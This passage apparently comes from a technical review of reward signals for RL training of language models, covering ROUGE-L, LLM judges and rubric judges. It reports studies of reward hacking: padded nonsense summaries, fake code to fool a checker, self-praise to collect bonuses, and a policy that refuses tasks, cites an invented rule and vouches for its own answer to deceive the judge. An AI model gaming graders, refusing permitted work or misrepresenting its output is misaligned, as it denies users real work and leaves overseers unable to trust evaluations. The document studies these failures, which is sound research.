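| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The LLM judges agreed with people most on originality and almost not at all on whether a text was appealing. Adding scored examples to the prompt, taking a vote of several judges or having them debate did not consistently improve the results. Asking a judge to compare each text with a reference made it less reliable overall, and its verdicts depended heavily on which reference was used.

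### Judging the structure of a story

LLM judges did better when Liu, Muston and colleagues tested them on logic and plot. The test set had 200 retellings, four for each of 50 changed stories, one by a person and three by different models. Three annotators rated whether each retelling was free of contradictions (logic), whether its events were connected (rationality) and whether it was as complete as the original. They also marked plot stages, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it, and retellings with more kinds of stages scored higher for narrative structure.

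The table gives the Spearman correlation between each person's ratings and the median of the other two people's, and between each judge's ratings and the median of all three people's.

| Criterion | One person, on average | Gemini 3 Flash | M-Prometheus-14B | Selene-1-mini-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Rationality | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
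| Narrative structure | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Prometheus and Selene, both open models built for evaluation, did worse than Gemini, a general-purpose model. Selene's four results average 0.22, although the paper's text gives the average as 0.25.

Gemini's 0.44 doesn't show that it judged better than a person, because a median of three ratings is a steadier target than a median of two. Suppose that any two people's ratings have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between one more person's ratings and the average of k others' is then

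r = ρ√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If the correlation between any two annotators' scores (ρ) is about 0.33, one annotator's scores have a correlation (r) of 0.40 with the mean of two others' scores and 0.44 with the mean of three others'. On average, then, Gemini agreed with the three annotators about as well as a fourth person would have.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from reporting results in different units. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to putting about 65% of pairs in the right order, so it is closer to an agreement rate of 73% than it looks. The table converts the correlations in this way, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution without ties.

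| Texts | Judge | What people judged | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories by people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Votes | 73% |
| Stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Preference | about 50% |
| Retellings, mostly by models | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic and structure | 65% |
| Reddit stories by people | Llama 3.3 70B | Creativity | 62% |
| Reddit stories by people | Llama 3.3 70B | Surprise | about 50% |
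| Persian texts by people | Seven judges, average | Creativity | 61% |
| Persian texts by GPT-3.5 | Seven judges, average | Creativity | 57% |
| Model-written texts without obvious errors | 14 judges, average | Preference | 54% |

The remaining differences have several possible causes. Claude saw both Reddit stories at once, while Llama scored stories one at a time and gave mostly 4s and 5s. The Reddit votes are also a steadier standard, because each total combines at least ten opinions, while the human ratings used to check Llama combine about two. Surprise may be harder to judge than contradictions or missing plot stages, which can be found in the text, because it depends on what a reader expected.

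Most of the studies differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which matters most. *CLIN* is more informative because it kept the judges and human raters the same while varying the dimension and the kind of author. Agreement between judges and raters varied widely across dimensions, and for overall creativity and emotion it was lower on model-written texts. In *LitBench*, Claude's agreement with human judgements was also lower on model-written stories, at chance compared with 73% on human-written ones. Several of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

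The encouraging result on Reddit stories is the least relevant to GRPO training, because GRPO compares rollouts written by the same model. A judge used to train a storytelling policy needs to be checked against human judgements of that policy's own stories, with several readers per pair to measure how much people agree. Even if the judge passes this check, further training may lead the policy to produce text that wins creative-writing comparisons by misleading the judge.

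## What models learn when trained on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They started with standard next-word prediction on human-written summaries, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model sampled one summary and wrote another by always choosing the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it outscored the other and less likely if it scored lower. The second summary's score served the same purpose as the group mean in GRPO. They did not use a KL penalty.

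Another version of the model continued training with the reward and the next-word loss together. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles for readability and for how well they captured the important points, on a scale of 1 to 10. Five workers rated each summary, without knowing which model had written it. The ROUGE scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
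|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE-L score and the least readable summaries. The mixed model kept less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L but got the best human ratings.

One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model trained on ROUGE-L began its summary with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. The summary later included the text "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also credited Button, instead of Hamilton, with beating Nico Rosberg. The summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries scored 42 and 44.

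The fragments are a form of padding that ROUGE-L can reward. At a score of 0.39, extra words raise the score if more than about one in five of them matches the reference in order, and "in", "and" and "the" can match that often without forming a sentence. Human summaries almost never contain such fragments, so the next-word loss makes them less likely.

### Does the damage always happen?

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) got an even worse result with a different network on the same news data. A ROUGE-L reward raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.44 to 41.60, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 when three people rated summaries of 50 articles. They gave the human-written summaries 7.27. The model's summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word runs,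 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, so the model was matching more words in order but keeping fewer of them together.

All the reinforcement runs in that study included some next-word loss, so adding it doesn't guarantee readable text. Two other runs combined ROUGE-L with two scores for how well a question-answering model could answer questions about the article from the summary. Readability was 5.94 in the run that weighted the three scores equally and 6.96 in the run that gave ROUGE-L a smaller weight. Both runs gave the next-word loss half the weight in training, which may partly explain their readability.

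Neither network was pretrained on a large collection of text, as current policies are. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* used T5-base, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, and added a KL penalty. It trained separate copies on different metrics, including ROUGE, and classed news summarisation as a task where reward hacking is not easy. People rated the summaries higher when reinforcement learning followed supervised training than when the model had supervised training alone. Those ratings cover several rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of ROUGE-L. Still, they suggest that broken sentences result partly from a weak starting model and the lack of a KL penalty.

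### Agreement with people as the policy improves

A ROUGE reward can also fail when the model's sentences are well formed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary a paid labeller preferred. The same model wrote both summaries in each pair, with the same sampling settings, so the task resembled ranking rollouts in a GRPO group. The tables label the metric only as ROUGE, so it may not be ROUGE-L.

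| Grader | 1.3B model, supervised | 6.7B model, supervised | 6.7B model, human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Always the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

The model in the last column was trained with a reward model of human preferences and never with ROUGE. Its training therefore didn't reward exploiting ROUGE, yet ROUGE did no better than guessing on its summaries.

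This is partly because the pairs became harder to tell apart. A weak model sometimes misses the main event of a post, so its summary lacks words in the reference. Once a model stops making such mistakes, its summaries differ mostly in emphasis and clarity, which have little to do with the reference's exact wording. Accidental differences in wording are still as large as before, so they increasingly determine which summary gets the higher ROUGE-L score. The labellers also agreed with each other less on these pairs, but the reward model still did much better than guessing.

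ROUGE may have kept some of its value. The labellers' lead over guessing roughly halved between the last two columns. If ROUGE's lead had also halved, it would have agreed with the labellers on about 53.5% of pairs. The measured agreement was 49.9%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, which doesn't rule out such a halving.

A policy's summaries can also become better than the references. In one post, a 20-year-old who once had a girlfriend for three years asks for advice before his first ever date. The human reference misleadingly calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", while the policy trained on human feedback correctly calls it his first ever date. Changing the policy's summary to match the reference would raise its ROUGE score but make it worse.

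Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. People also preferred summaries from the policies trained on human feedback to those from the supervised models, although the supervised models had slightly higher ROUGE scores.

GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so a metric that no longer distinguishes better outputs from worse ones would still produce full-strength updates, in directions unrelated to quality.

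Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE without training on it. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with three reward models. As the number of samples grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than those chosen by any of the reward models.

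This test gave ROUGE an advantage because it scored summaries against the reference for the same post, whereas a trained policy has no reference when it writes. When there are only a few samples, the highest-scoring summary may be one that covers the right events, but when there are 2,048, many cover them, and the highest score is more likely to go to one that happens to share the reference's phrasing.

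### Trivial answers to open questions

News articles and Reddit posts at least determine what a summary of them should contain. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested ROUGE-L on questions from Reddit's "explain like I'm five" forum, one source of Li and colleagues' training prompts. Each question had about 12 human answers, and a response's score was its highest ROUGE-L against any of them. The table gives scores out of 100 on the validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR look up documents before answering.

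| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer to a different question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |
| The human answer closest to another human answer | 26.2 |

Repeating the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems and nearly as high as a real human answer. On a separate test set, it scored 16.9, above RAG's 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR's 17.4. The question contains names and nouns that a real answer is likely to use, and repeating it makes the text long enough to score well.

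The new system scored 3.2 ROUGE-L points higher than the longest human answer, but people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, with the rest tied. They found both kinds of answer fluent, but the system's tended to wander off topic.

None of these systems had trained on ROUGE-L, so the scores show which texts the metric overrates, but not which ones a policy would learn to write. An instruction-following model will rarely repeat a question five times, so training has little chance to reinforce that. But the model may often restate the question in its opening sentence, and training could make it do so more often.

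### Ways to raise the score without writing better

The formula and these results point to four ways of earning more ROUGE-L without improving the text. Training experiments support them to different degrees.

| Method | Why it raises ROUGE-L | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the usual length of the references | A text half or twice the reference's length can't score above 0.67 | A ROUGE-2 reward made summaries longer |
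| Using generic phrases | Words found in most good answers match whichever one is the reference | None here; it follows from the formula |
| Adding common words in a likely order | "The", "in" and "and" match almost any reference | Meaningless endings in both news experiments |
| Copying from the source | References reuse words from the article or prompt | Mixed |

Paulus and colleagues report that when they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording or video. The reward counted matches with the correct emotion words and didn't penalize extra synonyms, so the model produced long lists of emotions. ROUGE-L limits this padding because each unmatched word lowers precision.

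A designer can also penalise excess length directly. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) used GRPO with SARI, a metric that compares a simplified sentence with both the original and a reference. If the model's sentence was more than five words longer than the reference, a penalty rapidly reduced its reward. This prevents padding but also ties the policy more closely to the reference's length, which may not suit a different good answer.

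Generic phrasing pays because the policy can't know which of many good answers will be the reference. Suppose a prompt has k equally likely references of the same length. They all share one set of words, in the same order, that makes up a fraction s of each reference, and they have nothing else in common. A policy that writes one of these answers perfectly scores 1 if it has picked the reference and s if it hasn't. Its expected score is

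s + (1 − s)/k

A policy that writes only the shared words always scores

2s/(1 + s)

The second score is higher when k is greater than 1 + 1/s. Human summaries of the same document score roughly 0.25 against one another. If s is 0.25, the shared words alone score higher than a perfect answer when there are more than five possible references, and the tides prompt has far more than five good answers.

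The exact threshold won't hold for real answers, because they don't all share one set of words, but words that appear in most answers will still be the safest choice. Taking the highest score over several references weakens the incentive to use these common words, because a specific answer has more chances to match.

Krishna and colleagues' system had a ROUGE-L score of 21.5 on the test set when it sampled fairly freely and 23.2 when it could choose only from the more probable words. The more predictable text scored higher, but this is indirect evidence about training on ROUGE-L because the system was not trained on it. The change in sampling may also have affected more than how generic the answers were.

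### Copying from the source

Copying raises ROUGE-L only to the extent that the reference repeats the source, so it should work better on news summaries than on stories.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* reports that policies learned to copy parts of their input when trained to write a sentence containing a given set of words or to describe data from a table. The starting model wrote nonsense on both tasks, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to it. Supervised training beforehand reduced the problem. The copying therefore came from the starting model and the penalty as well as the reward, and the rewards included metrics other than ROUGE-L.

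Training a summarisation model on a ROUGE reward doesn't inevitably increase copying. In *RewardsOfSum* (2021), models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning generally used more phrases that were absent from the article than a model trained only on next-word prediction. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of new three-word sequences rose by as much as 13.8 percentage points, and the ROUGE scores also improved. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) added a reward for new phrases to ROUGE. The resulting summaries contained more new phrases than those of earlier systems but still far fewer than human summaries, so a ROUGE reward may not be enough to bring a model's wording close to a person's.

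Rewards other than ROUGE-L can also lead a model to copy heavily. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer questions from a set of passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model found to be supported by the passages, with no comparison to a reference answer. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass this check, while sentences the model wrote itself failed 3.7 times as often as copied ones.

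| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the score on a separate test for correct short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Each penalty controlled copying but made another problem worse. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions, and about two-thirds of its sentences said so little that the checker accepted them based on the question alone.

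ROUGE-L would not reward the same behaviour. If the reference had 74 words, a 14-word answer could score at most 0.32, so ROUGE-L gives a policy little incentive to stop early. Copying a passage that the reference doesn't use wouldn't raise the score either. But a penalty for copying or length could similarly shift the policy towards behaviour the penalty doesn't cover.

The other parallel is that GRPO uses one advantage for a whole answer. Pham and colleagues found that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of those the model had written itself with support from the passages. Likewise, if the Button summary had been the highest-scoring rollout in a GRPO group, GRPO would have given its broken ending as much credit per word as its good opening.

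### Is imitating a mediocre reference reward hacking?

The broken news summaries are clear cases of reward hacking, because the score rose while the writing got worse. A policy that learns to write like a mediocre reference is harder to classify, because ROUGE-L measures closeness to the reference and the policy did move closer to it.

The effect on quality depends on how the policy's initial texts compare with the references. If they are worse, imitating the references should improve them as the reward rises. If they are already better, imitation makes them worse even as the reward rises. The second case fits the usual definition of reward hacking, but "a badly chosen target" describes it better, because the policy is imitating references worse than what it could already write, not exploiting a loophole in the formula.

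Human ratings of the references can help distinguish the two problems. In Scialom and colleagues' experiment, people rated the references 7.27 for readability and the policy's summaries 2.14, so the policy can't simply have learned to write like the references. Better references would not necessarily have helped, since "the" and "in" match good references as well as bad ones. If the references are mediocre and the policy's texts are about as good, better references are the obvious remedy.

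Many of the references for the CNN and Daily Mail articles were mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave them 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality, and gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, but they still got an estimated 5.68 after an adjustment for length. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the labellers scored the three sentences at least three points higher. The researchers found that 13 of those 20 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had published the references as highlights, often for readers who had already seen the headline. A policy that imitated them perfectly would write slightly worse summaries than a program that copied the first three sentences.

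## What models learn when trained on an LLM judge

A policy trained on an LLM judge can keep improving after it writes better than the reference examples, because its reward isn't tied to them. But the judge also makes mistakes. In their review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Most of those studies concern mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Evidence about open-ended tasks comes from a few experiments.

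### How much signal survives random errors

If a judge gives each text a reward of 1 or 0 and its mistakes are random, they multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Passing texts are those that deserve the reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of them that the judge rejects. J is the average reward of passing texts minus the average reward of failing texts. Once GRPO has subtracted the group mean, the policy can learn only from this difference. A perfect judge has a J of 1. When J is 0, the judge accepts passing and failing texts equally often, so its rewards contain no information. When J is negative, training favours the failing texts.

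*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also derives the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of passing texts exceeds that of failing texts by J/σ. The table applies this formula to a perfect judge and to two judges, each with a J of 0.6.

| Share of texts that pass | No errors | Judge accepts 40% of failing texts | Judge rejects 40% of passing texts |
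|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.20 |

False positives weaken the signal more when good texts are rare, and false negatives weaken it more when good texts are common. In one experiment, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write Python programs. With a J of 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. Without errors, it scored 20.8. These low scores mean that good programs were rare, which is when the formula predicts that false positives do more harm.

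As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that random errors only slow the policy's learning. Some experiments roughly match this. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test even though training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when training reversed the rewards for 30%. A KL penalty can also stop the policy short of the error-free result, and real training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can leave the policy permanently worse.

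### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

J is no longer a reliable guide once the policy can trigger a grader's mistakes, because the false-positive rate then rises during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, so that an exact checker could measure true accuracy throughout. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and added one type of error at a time to the rewards.

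Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly slowed learning. When the checker rejected every English answer, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still rose.

Wrongly accepted answers did lasting damage when the policy could learn to produce them. One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained a polite opening word. The policy adopted the word but still did the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker. Another checker accepted any answer that contained the name of a programming language. The policy began writing fake code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

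To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated what each answer's advantage would have been under the exact checker, then averaged it over the answers that contained the rewarded feature. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, these advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A feature that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones therefore averages −0.33. When they repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, the outcome tended to depend on this average and on how common the phrase was before training.

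| | Phrase tends to appear in correct answers | Phrase tends to appear in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | Phrase can spread, and accuracy levels off | Phrase dies out and does no harm |

A grader that makes fewer errors can produce a worse policy. When the grader accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, accuracy rose and then levelled off. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final policies were less accurate. The policies apparently learned from the one-sided error to guess too high or too low.

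### Which way graders err

Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers to maths problems and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. One exception to the pattern is a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

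Rejecting correct answers is a safer error than accepting wrong ones, because a policy can't exploit it to earn rewards, but it still hurts training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule checkers rejected 14% of correct maths answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written them. Having a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge recheck every answer the rules rejected raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

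Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge of that size, which increased the share of wrongly rejected answers it recovered from 49% to 62% on a fixed set of answers. But the fine-tuned judge was less useful for training, because the policy learned to fool it and reached a best average of only 55.6.

Rules usually err by rejecting good answers, but ROUGE-L errs in both directions. It scored a false near-copy of the dam sentence far above an accurate paraphrase. Gupta and Joshi observe that rules accept bad answers when they test a stand-in for the quality that matters, and ROUGE-L tests word overlap, which is such a stand-in.

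The errors to worry about are those a policy can learn to cause without seeing the reference, for example by matching the references' usual length and stock phrases. The checker that accepted near misses on both sides is a loose analogy. The policy trained with it got close to the right answers, earned full reward and stopped improving. Training on ROUGE-L can have worse results, as the broken news summaries show.

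### Adding a known bias to a judge

Because errors in grading arithmetic may not behave like errors in grading prose, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy either to follow detailed instructions or to answer health questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another checked for a single feature (particular words, blessings, self-praise or a particular layout) and added 0.5 to the score if it found it.

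In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The table shows when this became clear and gives an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in others.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
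| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy tended to find a bias sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers. Training on the rubric score would already have made such features more common. The correlation isn't perfect, and six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bias, possibly because blessings were rare in answers to instructions and the layout was rare in answers about health.

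Exploiting a bias could leave the policy worse than before training. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On the other task, the self-praising policy fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following, but its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers.

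The steps in the table won't apply to ordinary training, because a fixed bonus for one feature is easier to exploit than the smaller, overlapping biases of a normal judge.

### Deceiving the gold judge

In Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges, the errors came from the judges themselves. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as a "gold" judge and treated its scores as the measure of true quality. It scored about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. They then used the smaller judges to provide rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. After training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

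Most policies trained on the small judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but their gold scores rose for a while and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Other small judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they wrote out their own reasoning before scoring. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges of this type, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. To find out why, the researchers read about 100 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy had learned to refuse the task, justify the refusal with an invented rule and vouch for its own answer.

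The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about attempts to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues added warnings about this specific behaviour, but the gold judge still gave the refusals high scores.

How well a small judge agreed with the gold judge didn't predict the outcome. In the table, 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores after training |
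|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, learned only from gold scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from gold reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, learned only from gold scores | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from gold reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained on them turned out very different. A plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also learns its mistakes, so the same texts fool both. The length of a judge's reasoning also mattered. Policies trained on an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning showed more reward hacking than those whose judge wrote about 200. The policies with the best gold scores were trained on the judge that wrote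 nearly 1,000.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers used a similar deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

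A refusal is clearly a bad answer to a request for a story, even without a panel of readers to confirm it. A held-out judge can therefore give a very high score to a policy that has stopped doing its task. The other two policies didn't score this high on the benchmark, so the outcome isn't inevitable. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company and may share weaknesses that other judges lack.

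### A judge that misreads the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated their policies with a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to guard against shared weaknesses. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each.

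Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to see what the policy learned from training. They took the criteria that the training judge newly credited at the later checkpoint and measured the point-weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

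By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited points were wrong according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, differed between the two judges in the same way. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy scored 0.316 at step 450.

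The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The last column shows what each might look like for the tides prompt.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Names the Moon's pull and says high tide comes twice a day"; the answer names only the Moon's pull |
| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Says that the Earth spins"; the answer says only that the beach moves |
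| Accepts a related idea or a general match of topic | 29.4% | "Says that the Moon pulls the sea"; the answer says that the Moon and the sea are connected |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. This suggests that the policy wrote more of the answers that judges already tended to over-credit, rather than finding a new way to exploit them. The exact percentages depend on how language models sorted the mistakes into these groups.

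The panel can also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure of accuracy, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Such mistakes are a less likely explanation for the rising rate under the weak judge, although each configuration was trained only once.

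### Measuring progress from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that uses no judge. Their "self-internalization gap" compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric.

They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then calculated the log-probability that the policy assigned to each answer, averaged over its tokens, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is

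Δ = mean(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Suppose the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. Δ is then −0.4, so removing the rubric reduces the probability of a typical token by about a third (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

The method works because the policy wrote much better answers when its prompt included the rubric. Before training, its medical answers received a panel score of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training on the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to a peak of only 0.38.

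In all four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't help locate that peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. Longer answers don't explain the result, because answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where Δ stopped improving.

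This check measures how close the policy has come to answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric itself. A policy that learns to satisfy a bad rubric still appears to improve.

### A rubric that leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues isolated the judge's errors by keeping the rubric and changing the judge, and the rubric's errors by keeping the panel of models and removing the rubric. The panel compared answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it.

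The panel also rated both policies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria that asked for a fact, a warning or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

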